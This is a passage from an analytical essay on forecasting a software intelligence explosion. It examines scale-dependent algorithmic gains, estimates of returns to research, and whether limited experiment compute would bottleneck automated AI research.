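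If compute stopped growing, time horizons would keep growing at 46% of their old speed only if algorithms improved just as quickly without the extra compute. In the model that Whitfill and colleagues use, they would not. Experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic research in that model, so in the long run the growth of algorithms is proportional to the growth of compute, and halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizons. Adding human researchers as a second input changes that reduction only slightly, from 50% to about 45%.

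The same history supports both an accounting in which algorithms contribute nearly half of progress and a causal model in which all progress depends on compute. Neither is evidence about whether a software intelligence explosion could happen. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that they rule one out by assumption. They do so because they consider a compute bottleneck plausible and because the assumption simplifies the mathematics.

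### Gains that grow with compute

Every estimate so far has treated an improvement in algorithms as a fixed multiplier, so that a method that halves the compute needed for a small model also halves it for a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small language models with and without particular innovations from the past decade and comparing the compute each version needed to reach the same result.

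The researchers could not find the 22,000-fold gain. Most of the changes they tested saved less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped, so the changes together delivered a 7.9-fold improvement over an older design, rather than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the individual gains. Adding generous estimates from other studies for untested innovations, including better data, brought the total to about 76-fold. That is roughly 1.5-fold a year over eleven years, and it leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

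Their explanation is that some innovations save more compute the larger the training run. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical algorithm that reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2 at 10^15 operations and by a factor of 1,000 at 10^25. A researcher who tested it only on small models would think it was a minor improvement.

The main real example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Before 2017, many language models used a design called the LSTM (long short-term memory). In the experiments, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest standard of text prediction, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate the two curves to the scale of 2023 training runs, an early transformer's advantage grows to 352 times.

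A change in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text contributes a factor of 3.7, if they followed the published rules. Everything else contributes 2.6. All the factors multiplied together give about 3,360, within a factor of 6.5 of the 22,000 to be explained. Measured in logarithms, the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the 3,360.

This dependence on scale changes what the annual rate means. Compute for notable AI systems grew about 4.1-fold a year, so the transformer's advantage over the LSTM kept widening without any further invention. That widening looks like steady algorithmic progress in the residual. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger transformers that all share one later innovation. The series gains 63% in efficiency each year when compared with an LSTM, but it has a constant twofold advantage over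 a transformer without the innovation, and so shows no annual gain. When gains depend on scale, setting S to 1 in a base year therefore fixes more than the units, because the choice of base algorithm also determines the growth rate.

Whether an estimate includes gains that depend on scale can greatly change a model's input. One of the four estimates pooled in Tadepalli's calibration includes only the factor of 2.6 that does not depend on scale, which is about 9% a year. The other three have central estimates of 2.5-fold to 3.2-fold a year.

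The basic effect has direct support, because the transformer's advantage grew within the range of sizes that Gundlach and colleagues trained. The 88% is much less secure, because they extrapolate from models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, unrelated to those of a takeoff model) to runs of 1.3 × 10^22 operations. Over that distance, a small error in either slope produces a large error in the result. Tadepalli, citing an earlier version of the paper, gives the total as 6,930, about twice the current figure.

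Better tuning of LSTMs might also narrow the gap, since researchers have put far more work into scaling transformers. A fair test at the 2023 scale would require many runs to tune the LSTM at each size. A single run at that scale would occupy one H100 at full speed for about 150 days, and Gundlach and colleagues consider such tuning infeasible for much larger models.

### Two formulas with the same past

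Cunningham and colleagues use a pair of formulas to show what scale dependence could do to a forecast. They write C for capability, T for training compute and A for software efficiency. The conventional formula is a simple product:

C = A · T

The alternative caps the benefit of algorithms at what the available compute can exploit:

C = min(A, T) · T

Here min(A, T) means the smaller of A and T. As long as A is smaller than T, the formulas are identical. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until compute catches up.

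Suppose A and T both start at 1, A grows 3-fold a year, and T grows 4.5-fold a year. After three years, compute stops growing while algorithms keep improving at the same pace.

| Year | A | T | C, product formula | C, capped formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 20.3 | 182 | 182 |
| 3 (compute freezes) | 27 | 91.1 | 2,460 | 2,460 |
| 4 | 81 | 91.1 | 7,380 | 7,380 |
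| 5 | 243 | 91.1 | 22,100 | 8,300 |
| 6 | 729 | 91.1 | 66,400 | 8,300 |
| 7 | 2,187 | 91.1 | 199,000 | 8,300 |

No amount of data on C and T from the first three years could favour one formula over the other, so the form of the equation is not structurally identifiable from those data. The formulas still agree for the first thirteen months after the freeze, but four years after it they differ by a factor of 24.

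A forecast of software-only progress covers the lower half of this table. GATE and the AI Futures Model use effective compute, which is the product formula, so software gains can substitute for chips without limit, or up to whatever ceiling the modeller sets on software. Under the capped formula, capability can rise by at most a factor of 3.4 after the freeze. Automating research would not raise that cap. If AI made algorithms improve ten times faster, capability would reach the cap in weeks instead of thirteen months. The choice of formula matters much less when a forecast has compute growing quickly, because the cap keeps rising.

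Cunningham and colleagues offer the capped formula as an extreme case. Gundlach and colleagues' results are evidence against the simple product, but they are also consistent with many intermediate formulas in which extra compute makes algorithms more valuable without a hard limit.

Cunningham and colleagues also argue that even if past algorithmic progress depended strongly on scale, this might not limit a future takeoff. Developers had ever more compute, so they looked for algorithms that worked well with more compute. They had little reason to look for methods that would get more out of a fixed stock of chips, or for designs too demanding to test. If compute stopped growing, or if a company told its AI researchers to improve themselves on the chips they had, the search could shift toward efficient small training runs. Economists call this directed technical change. On this view, scale dependence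 comes partly from the past decade's incentives, and a cap fitted to that decade would be too low.

### Efficiency at several fixed scales

The two formulas give the same capabilities for the combinations of algorithms and compute that the leading developers used in the past. They disagree about other combinations, which researchers can test without waiting for compute to stop growing. In the example, for a small model trained with the algorithms of year 3 (A = 27) and the compute of year 1 (T = 4.5), the product formula predicts a capability of 122 and the capped formula predicts 20. With the compute of year 2, the predictions are 547 and 410. With the compute of year 3, they are the same.

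The useful experiment is therefore to train each year's best algorithms at several fixed amounts of compute, from very small to as large as researchers can afford, and record how much compute they save over the previous year's at each size. If the saving is the same at every size, algorithms act as a fixed multiplier and effective compute is a sound concept. If the saving grows with size, the results show how quickly, and a modeller could replace the product of algorithmic efficiency and compute with a fitted curve. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies for estimates of this kind. Ho and colleagues say they assumed equal rates at all scales only because they lacked the data to test that assumption.

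A grid of past algorithms would still describe only what people found while compute was growing. Learning what they would find without more compute requires a record of researchers working for years toward a small, fixed target. The closest record so far is of the training time needed to match GPT-2, which fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year at a capability far below the frontier, and none of it comes from the switch away from LSTMs, since GPT-2 is already a transformer. This is much faster than the small-scale progress Gundlach and colleagues found, and some of the difference may come from people deliberately looking for savings at that size. Some may also come from better data, or from code that uses each chip more fully, which shortens training without reducing the number of operations.

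## What does past progress reveal about the returns to research?

The growth rate of software efficiency measures past progress. To forecast the progress AI researchers will make, a modeller also needs λ, which represents the effect of added effort, and β, which represents rising difficulty. Most work on whether a software intelligence explosion is possible focuses on the returns to research, r = λ/β.

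### Dividing one growth rate by another

Write g_S for the growth rate of software efficiency and g_R for the growth rate of research effort. The law of motion is then

g_S = δ · R^λ · S^(−β)

During balanced growth g_S is constant, so the right-hand side must be constant too. R^λ grows at the rate λ·g_R, while S^(−β) shrinks at the rate β·g_S. Their product stays constant only if the two rates cancel:

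λ · g_R = β · g_S

r = λ/β = g_S / g_R

Suppose efficiency triples every year while effort grows 2.5-fold. Their natural logarithms then rise by 1.1 and 0.92 a year, so r, the ratio of these two rates, is 1.2. This calculation doesn't determine either exponent alone.

Real series are less regular than this, but often only slightly. Erdil and colleagues fitted the law to US productivity and research staff from 1948 to 2014. The two series are so closely correlated (0.974) that 67 annual figures are only about as useful as three for estimating the exponents separately. The best fit puts λ at 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, and β at 5.42 with a standard error of 2.51. The ratio of λ to β is estimated fairly precisely, at 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06, assuming that more research does not slow progress.

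### Why the threshold is r = 1

When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, as in Ord's extreme case, the growth rate is proportional to S^(λ−β). Progress therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is above 1.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers instead, they last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if that pattern continued, an infinite series of doublings would take eight months in total. Progress stays at a constant pace when each doubling needs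 exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

The toy model leaves out duplicated effort, so λ is 1 and r is 0.63 in the fizzle and 1.7 in the explosion. Duplication would slow both without moving the threshold, which depends only on the ratio r. This ratio attracts so much attention because it is the only combination of λ and β that can be inferred from steady growth, and it also determines whether progress would speed up or slow down, provided it stays the same once AI does the research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the same condition in words, that self-improvement must outpace the growing difficulty of new ideas, and adds a separate condition about compute.

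### One past, two futures

The ratio r does not determine how fast any of this would happen. The exponents λ = 0.96 and β = 0.80 give an r of 1.2, as do λ = 0.30 and β = 0.25, and both pairs reproduce a past in which effort grew 2.5-fold and efficiency tripled each year. The second pair matches the median values in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, where 0.30 is the exponent on labour alone.

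Now let AI take over. With S set to 1 at the handover and g₀ for the growth rate at that moment, the growth rate after t years is

g₀ / (1 − (λ − β) · g₀ · t)

This becomes infinite after 1/((λ − β)·g₀) years. Software would reach some limit before then, but the date is a convenient measure of how sharp the acceleration is.

| | λ = 0.96, β = 0.80 | λ = 0.30, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | 1.2 | 1.2 |
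| Past growth in efficiency | 3-fold a year | 3-fold a year |
| Effect of a tenfold jump in effort on the growth rate | 9.1 times faster | 2.0 times faster |
| Rise in S needed to double the growth rate, with AI supplying the effort | 76-fold | about a million-fold |
| Time until the model diverges, with no jump at the handover | 5.7 years | 18 years |
| Time until the model diverges, after a tenfold jump | 7.5 months | 9 years |

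The speed depends on λ − β, which is 0.16 for the larger pair and 0.05 for the smaller. Historical growth rates can't distinguish the two pairs.

The uncertainty becomes extreme when the jump is larger than tenfold. Davidson and Houlden imagine an AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in labour. If extra speed counts the same as extra copies, software progress would become nearly 700 times faster under the larger pair and about 8 times faster under the smaller pair. They base their own estimate, a speed-up between 2 and 32 with a median of 8, mainly on surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic model rather than on history.

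Any forecast that gives a duration therefore assumes values for the exponents, even if it doesn't state them. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. They calculate that if r stayed at such levels and nothing else slowed progress, full automation would make AI progress ten times faster within about a year and a half. In the example above, with no initial jump, a tenfold acceleration takes 5 years with the larger exponents and 16 with the smaller. With Erdil and colleagues' median exponents for computer vision, 1.41 and 0.99, it takes about two years. Those medians are very uncertain, and a λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers duplicate one another's work.

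A small λ also makes progress slow more gradually when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson consider an r of 0.7, a λ of 1 and a first doubling that takes one month. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, and efficiency rises about 30-fold in a little under a year. With a λ of 0.3 instead, each doubling takes only 9% longer, and efficiency rises more than 300-fold in a year. Efficiency could therefore rise a lot in a year even with r below 1, depending on λ, which the historical data doesn't settle.

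### What a sudden change in effort would show

To separate λ from β, a modeller needs research effort to depart from steady growth. Suppose effort jumps tenfold overnight, with people still doing the work, and then keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. Difficulty depends on efficiency, which has had no time to change, so the immediate change in the growth rate depends only on λ. The growth rate rises 9.1-fold with the larger exponents and 2.0-fold with the smaller ones.

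After a year, efficiency is 8.9 times what it would have been without the jump if the exponents are large, and 2.4 times if they are small. Both figures eventually approach the same limit, 10^1.2, or about 16. The ratio r determines how much the extra effort eventually yields, and λ determines how soon. Records that give only a total over a decade or two can therefore be enough to estimate r reasonably well, but they provide almost no information about λ. Estimating λ requires frequent measurements around a sharp change in effort.

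Data on the chess program Stockfish come closest to determining the returns to research. Its developers try out proposed changes on a shared testing network, and Erdil and colleagues use the number of tests per day to measure research effort. They have 255 measurements of the program's efficiency between 2013 and 2024, and the number of tests does not simply rise in step with efficiency. They estimate a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, with standard errors of 0.08 and 0.07, much smaller than those for the US economy. When they fitted the model to the first 80% of the data, the remaining data were about 16 times as probable if effort could affect progress as they were with λ set to zero.

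That is respectable evidence that testing effort influenced progress, but Erdil and colleagues call it weaker than they would like. People may run more tests when they have promising ideas to try, in which case the ideas cause both the effort and the progress. Economists usually address this problem by finding something that affects progress only by changing effort, such as a budget cut made for unrelated reasons. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a variable for Stockfish but did not find a convincing one.

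Dividing the growth rates is also unreliable when growth departs from the steady path. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year and its testing 23%, which gives an r of 2.4, but the full statistical fit gives 0.83, on the other side of the threshold. Such a gap can arise when a record begins shortly after a surge in effort, because part of the growth it shows is a delayed result of the surge. In the worked example, someone who started recording the day after the tenfold jump would calculate an r of about 1.5 over the next ten years, although the true value is 1.2 with either pair of exponents.

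The data on language models are not yet detailed enough for the fuller analysis. In Epoch AI's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill had only an average growth rate for software and had to assume that progress was constant, so they could not measure how progress responded to changes in research effort. They propose experiments instead, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing how much each group discovers.

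Even a good estimate of λ might not hold for a very large increase in research effort. Ho and Whitfill point out that the law of motion puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. With enough researchers, it predicts unlimited progress in five minutes, although experiments take time to run and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current level of software limits how much extra effort can achieve, but this version is harder to estimate.

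### The published estimates

The table gives the main estimates. A range is a 90% interval unless the last column says otherwise.

| Source | Field | Data | Central r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | US economy | Productivity and research staff, 1948–2014 | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | Stockfish efficiency and tests, 2013–2024 | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
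| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | Average efficiency growth 2012–2022, authors of papers | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Average growth in data efficiency 2015–2019, authors of papers | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | Average efficiency growth 1997–2018, authors of papers | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | Average efficiency growth 1998–2018, authors of papers | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
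| Eth and Davidson | AI software, compute fixed | Earlier estimates, adjusted by judgement | – | 0.5 to 2 (best guess) |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software after full automation | Computer vision estimate, adjusted by judgement | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 (whole range) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Vision, reinforcement learning, language models | Average efficiency growth, numbers of papers | 1.2 to 1.9 | Wide |
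| Ho and Whitfill | OpenAI, 2022–2025 | Growth of compute spending and staff | about 0.96 | Not given |

Most of the ranges include the threshold of 1. The central estimate for chess is below 1, but by little more than one standard error. The solvers are clearly above 1, and the US economy is clearly below it. Ho and Whitfill's central estimate is highest for language models, and they report that the 90% interval for that field also exceeds 1. However, they stress that the uncertainties are large and that the intervals for the three fields overlap.

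Four of Erdil and colleagues' six estimates each use a single observation, the average growth in efficiency over the whole period. The law of motion has three unknown constants, and fitting it by ordinary methods takes at least four measurements of efficiency. So they began with deliberately vague assumptions about λ and β, which put r anywhere between 0.03 and 37, and updated them on the one observation. For computer vision, this narrowed r to a threefold range, but λ could still be anything from 0.29 to 6.0, a 21-fold range, and β was nearly as uncertain. The result also depends on the choice of initial assumptions, and one cannot tell from a single observation whether the law fits the field at all.

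### Which field resembles AI research?

An r of 3.5 and an r of 0.25 imply very different futures, so the forecast depends heavily on which field one takes as a guide. Eth and Davidson give computer vision the most weight because, of the fields that have been properly analyzed, it is the closest to current AI. They also mention preliminary work at Epoch AI suggesting that language models have an r at least as high. They consider chess, the solvers and the other fields less relevant.

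They also try a broader comparison. The median class of computer algorithms has become 28% more efficient each year on problems with large datasets, while US employment and degrees in computing grew about 7% a year, which suggests an r of around 4. They advise taking this with "an especially large grain of salt". Nearly half of the classes hardly improved, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency in less than a year, so estimates of r based on individual classes would vary enormously.

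Returns to research have been even higher in computer hardware. Davidson earlier estimated r at about 7 for computing hardware over its history and 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though Eth and Davidson think these estimates may be somewhat too high. In most other fields, returns to research diminish faster than they have in software. Davidson and Houlden take this as a reason to expect r to fall as AI software matures.

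### What counts as research effort?

Because r equals output growth divided by input growth, overestimating the growth of research effort makes r too low. In computer vision, efficiency doubled every nine months and the ratio of growth rates is 1.45, which implies that the number of authors grew by about 89% a year. Erdil and colleagues count people who published papers involving both computer vision and deep learning, the type of machine learning that took over the field after 2012. Deep learning started from a small base, so this count grows much faster than a count of everyone who works on computer vision. If actual effort grew by 50% a year, r would be 2.3. For r to be 1, it would have to have grown 2.5-fold a year.

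A count of people in one field also misses help from elsewhere. The transformer uses residual connections, which carry information past some of a network's layers. These came largely from work on computer vision, so a count of language researchers leaves out the people who developed them. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, whose data on the US economy Erdil and colleagues used, had an extreme version of this problem when they studied the falling price of light. The price depended on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they could not construct a research series that covered them all. They left out this case and others like it, so which fields have published estimates depends partly on where someone could find a plausible measure of research effort.

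Ho and Whitfill expect that leaving out academic research makes estimates of r too low for language models. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would lower the measured growth of research effort and raise r. But they also suggest that ideas from outside the companies may be less useful, because nobody knows whether they will work at the scale of the largest training runs. If so, leaving out academics biases r less.

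A count of people or papers also treats everyone as equally productive. Eth and Davidson note that the average quality of researchers may have changed over the decade. If newcomers to a fast-growing field are less able than the people already in it, headcount overstates how fast research effort grew, and the true r is higher than the estimate.

### From cheaper training to more researchers

The historical data measure training efficiency, which is how much compute it takes to train a model to a given level of performance. But the feedback loop depends on how much research a company can do with its chips once the model exists. Davidson and Houlden convert the first quantity into the second in two ways and get different answers.

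The more cautious estimate counts only savings in running costs. A fourfold improvement in training efficiency makes a model between two and four times cheaper to run, so the estimate of 1.4 from computer vision falls to about 1. Other techniques reduce running costs without changing training, such as storing a model's numbers at lower precision or sending easy tasks to a smaller model. Davidson and Houlden raise their estimate to between 1 and 2 to account for these techniques.

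Their main estimate also counts gains in ability. A company can use better training methods to build a more capable model instead of a cheaper one, and a more capable researcher may be worth more than two ordinary ones. Small machine learning experiments suggest that doubling training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings in the number of researchers, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. They settle on 2. From there they make four further adjustments:

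| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting value from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training produces more capable researchers | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| No new hardware scales to explore | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by the time AI research is automated | 1.2 |

The final value is close to the starting one only because a near-tripling and a 70% cut roughly cancel. Every step after the first row depends on judgement, and several could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.5.

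Ho and Whitfill are less sure that allowing for ability raises r. They agree that a more intelligent researcher could be worth far more than several ordinary ones, since any number of copies of GPT-2 would achieve little. But if the research is supposed to produce ability, one should measure its output as ability too. Ability has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, which would lower r.

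### The compute that researchers also had

Researchers' experiments have used more compute each year, and the extra compute has helped produce progress. An estimate that counts only people as an input therefore overstates their contribution.

In Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, staff grew by about 0.85 log points a year from 2022 to 2025, spending on compute by about 1.3, and software efficiency by about 1.1. Dividing the growth in efficiency by the growth in staff alone gives an r of 1.3. But compute accounted for roughly two-thirds of research spending, and Ho and Whitfill use this share as its weight in research effort. Combined effort then grew by about 1.15 log points a year, and r is 0.96. Including compute therefore moves the estimate across the threshold of 1. A different rate of algorithmic progress could also do this. With the same combined effort, a rate of 2.7-fold a year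 gives an r of 0.86, and a rate of tenfold gives 2.0.

If compute stops growing, estimates of r need a further correction, because AI then multiplies only the labour part of research effort. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if labour has a third of the weight and can substitute moderately for compute, every estimate of r should be divided by three before it is compared with 1. This lowers their central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9 down to 0.4 to 0.6, all below the threshold.

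Davidson and Houlden reduce r by only a quarter, from 4 to 3, for the same reason. They argue that the most informative experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown along with the supply of compute, so researchers have not been able to do more such experiments each year and would lose little if the supply stopped growing. The small size of the cut depends on this argument. Their model gives labour half the weight in research, and compute has grown faster than staff, so they would have to cut r by more than half if the extra compute had been fully useful.

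Eth and Davidson lower their best guess by more, from a range of 1 to 4 down to 0.5 to 2, and give reasons for not lowering it further. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, which suggests that small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. AI researchers might also waste fewer experiments on bugs and poor designs.

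The forecast depends largely on which of these corrections is used. Davidson and Houlden draw r from a range that extends threefold either side of a median of 1.2, which gives a 58% chance that progress speeds up after full automation. Replacing their 25% reduction with Ho and Whitfill's division by three, while keeping the other adjustments, lowers the median to about 0.5. If the range still extends threefold either side of the median, the chance falls to about 21%.

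## Can past data show whether a shortage of compute would slow automated research?

Davidson and Houlden's reduction of a quarter and Ho and Whitfill's division by three reflect different views about how much research effort would rise if AI multiplied research labour while the number of chips stayed fixed. Extra researchers could make better use of the same chips, but beyond some point they might be waiting to use them.

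Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Their usual formula, the constant-elasticity production function, builds research effort R from labour L and experiment compute K:

R = [a · L^ρ + (1 − a) · K^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

L and K both start at 1, and a is the weight on labour. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the product L^a · K^(1−a), which economists call Cobb–Douglas. When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for missing compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and if compute is fixed, effort stays below a fixed limit however much labour is added.

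If the weights are equal and labour rises 100-fold at fixed compute, effort rises 10-fold, the square root of 100, when σ is 1. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and effort rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or 1.98 times its old level.

| σ | Both inputs × 100 | Labour × 10, compute fixed | Labour × 100, compute fixed | Labour × 10,000, compute fixed | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | None |
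| 1 | 100 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.87 | 100 | 2.9 | 6.8 | 23 | About 100 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu work out how the threshold for a software intelligence explosion depends on σ, assuming AI can fully replace human researchers. If σ is above 1, the condition is the usual r > 1. If σ is exactly 1, r times labour's weight must exceed 1, and Ho and Whitfill's division by three is this case with a weight of one third. If σ is below 1, progress can accelerate indefinitely only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. With a negative β, a fixed number of human researchers would be enough for an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. But this condition describes the very long run, and with σ at 0.87, the ceiling is so high that research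 could speed up a great deal before coming near it.

### Why past growth hides σ

The first column of results in the table is the same in every row because, if labour and compute grow at the same rate, research effort also grows at that rate, whatever the value of σ. Even perfect records of such a period would therefore not determine σ.

Compute has grown faster than staff at real companies, but not by enough to give a good estimate of σ. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives growth rates for OpenAI that imply compute spending rose about 49-fold in three years and staff about 13-fold. If compute and labour have equal weights, research effort grew 2.7-fold a year with a σ of 0.5, 2.9-fold with 1 and 3.0-fold with 2. Estimates of software progress over similar years range from under threefold to tenfold a year, which is too wide to show which σ is right. But a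 100-fold increase in labour alone would raise effort 2-fold, 10-fold or 30-fold, respectively, under the same three values.

### Inferring substitution from prices

Whitfill and Wu therefore use a different kind of data, the prices of the two inputs. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will use more compute per researcher when chips get cheaper relative to wages, and the size of this response reveals σ. If the relative price of compute halves, compute per researcher should rise by 41% with σ at 0.5, double with σ at 1, and quadruple with σ at 2. The equation they estimate is

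ln(K/L) = σ · ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

Whitfill and Wu's data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. They report 27 observations, each for one firm in one year, although the years they list add up to 25. Headcounts come from the data company PitchBook and don't separate researchers from other staff. Wages come from financial statements where these exist, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They price compute at the rental rates of the chips each firm was probably using, and assume that AI did none of the research before 2025.

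The estimated σ is 2.58, so labour and compute look like strong substitutes. But this version ignores the growing size of frontier models. If researchers have to test ideas at close to the scale of the largest training runs, the useful input is the number of such tests, which is research compute divided by training compute. Training runs have grown so quickly that each near-frontier experiment has become more expensive relative to wages, even as chips have become cheaper. In their second version, Whitfill and Wu replace compute with the number of frontier experiments, which adds training compute to the regression. The estimate falls to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

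The table gives their estimates for different samples and methods, with standard errors in brackets.

| Sample or method | σ with compute as the input | σ with frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
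| Local wages used to isolate changes in labour cost | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

In the first column, calculating compute prices differently moves σ from 2.58 to 0.89, across the threshold of 1. The estimate from 2020 onwards is within one standard error of 1. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, which overstates how consistent the first column is.

They are cautious about the overall finding, saying that neither version is obviously right and that the data are unreliable and come from only four firms. Much of the variation also comes from companies scaling up their training runs, partly because larger models worked better. In the first version, scaling done for that reason can look like a response to cheap chips.

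### The missing series on research compute

Whitfill and Wu also lacked figures for research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every firm and year. They acknowledge that this could badly distort the second version, because a constant ratio implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed.

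It also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, as a control and, divided by three, as part of the outcome. The estimate of σ then depends only on how much staff numbers vary with relative prices among observations with the same training compute, which is weak evidence about experiments. The overlap weakens one of the paper's arguments against the first version, that adding training compute should not have changed the estimate if that version were correct. A control that is part of the outcome could change the estimate even if the first version were correct.

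The ratio of experiment compute to training compute is also very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs used 10%. This nine-to-one ratio is 27 times the one Whitfill and Wu use for the same company and year, though the two sources may draw the line between research and training differently. The constant in the regression would absorb a constant error, but a ratio that drifted over the decade would bias both estimates. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

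### Have frontier experiments been a bottleneck?

The two versions disagree about whether research needs experiments near the frontier. In a note with almost the same title, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson argues that past data suggest it does not. Over ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. If these were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he thinks it did not. This is some evidence against a σ near zero. But these experiments mattered most at the leading companies, whose own chip supplies may have grown faster than the world's, so the number they could run may not have fallen.

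The history of individual algorithmic advances suggests, by contrast, that a shortage of compute would slow automated research. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a literature review and small-scale tests by a University of Chicago team, which found that developers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest advances. But developers had little reason to look for advances that needed less compute while their supply kept growing. Epoch AI elsewhere calls the argument that compute is a bottleneck suggestive, but its evidence shaky.

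Another possible source is the rest of the economy, where economists have estimated σ between labour and physical capital many times. Davidson has heard of values of ρ from −1.2 to −0.15, which correspond to a σ between 0.45 and 0.87. One estimate for US manufacturing is 0.7, and on his calculation it would limit AI software progress to about six times its present speed, however many AI researchers there were. He gives several reasons to expect a higher σ in AI research:

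- Most estimates measure what happens within a year or so. Over longer periods, firms reorganise production around the input they have more of, and σ comes out higher.
- The estimates cover more workers, but not workers who are more able or think faster.
- The number of experiments grows as well, for the reason Eth and Davidson give, that better algorithms make each one cheaper.
- AI research may have several routes to progress, and it needs only one that uses little compute.

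The third reason fails if experiments have to keep up with the frontier, because better algorithms then raise the standard that experiments must meet as well as making it easier to reach. The strongest objection to methods of this kind seems to be Davidson's, which concerns extrapolation. The ratio of labour to capital typically varies only about twofold in the underlying data, while a software intelligence explosion could change it by several orders of magnitude.

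His own range for σ, about 0.83 to 1, comes largely from his judgement about the ceiling on the speed-up. He finds it implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that they would do so less than thirtyfold. AI Futures Project also estimates the ceiling by answering hypothetical questions. Its range for the speed-up from unlimited coding labour, 2 to 201, corresponds to a σ between 0.5 and 0.88 in the equal-weights formula.

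### Tasks and inputs

Takeoff models also use σ for substitution between tasks, and the two uses are easy to confuse. If writing code and choosing experiments are complements, for example, AI that can only write code will leave people choosing experiments as the bottleneck. That bottleneck disappears once AI can do every task, but a shortage of experiment compute can remain because it limits AI researchers too.

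| Model | σ between labour and experiment compute | σ between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, as Kwa reports it | About 0.87 | About 0.33 |
| Kwa | 1 | 0 |
| Tadepalli | Not modelled | 0.61 |
| GATE | Not modelled separately | Complements, adjustable by the user |

*GATE* measures research effort by spending and applies substitution to tasks across the whole economy. Tadepalli states that his model does not cover bottlenecks in experiment compute, so his estimate of a 49% chance of a software intelligence explosion does not account for them. Putting his 0.61 into the formula for labour and compute would be a mistake.

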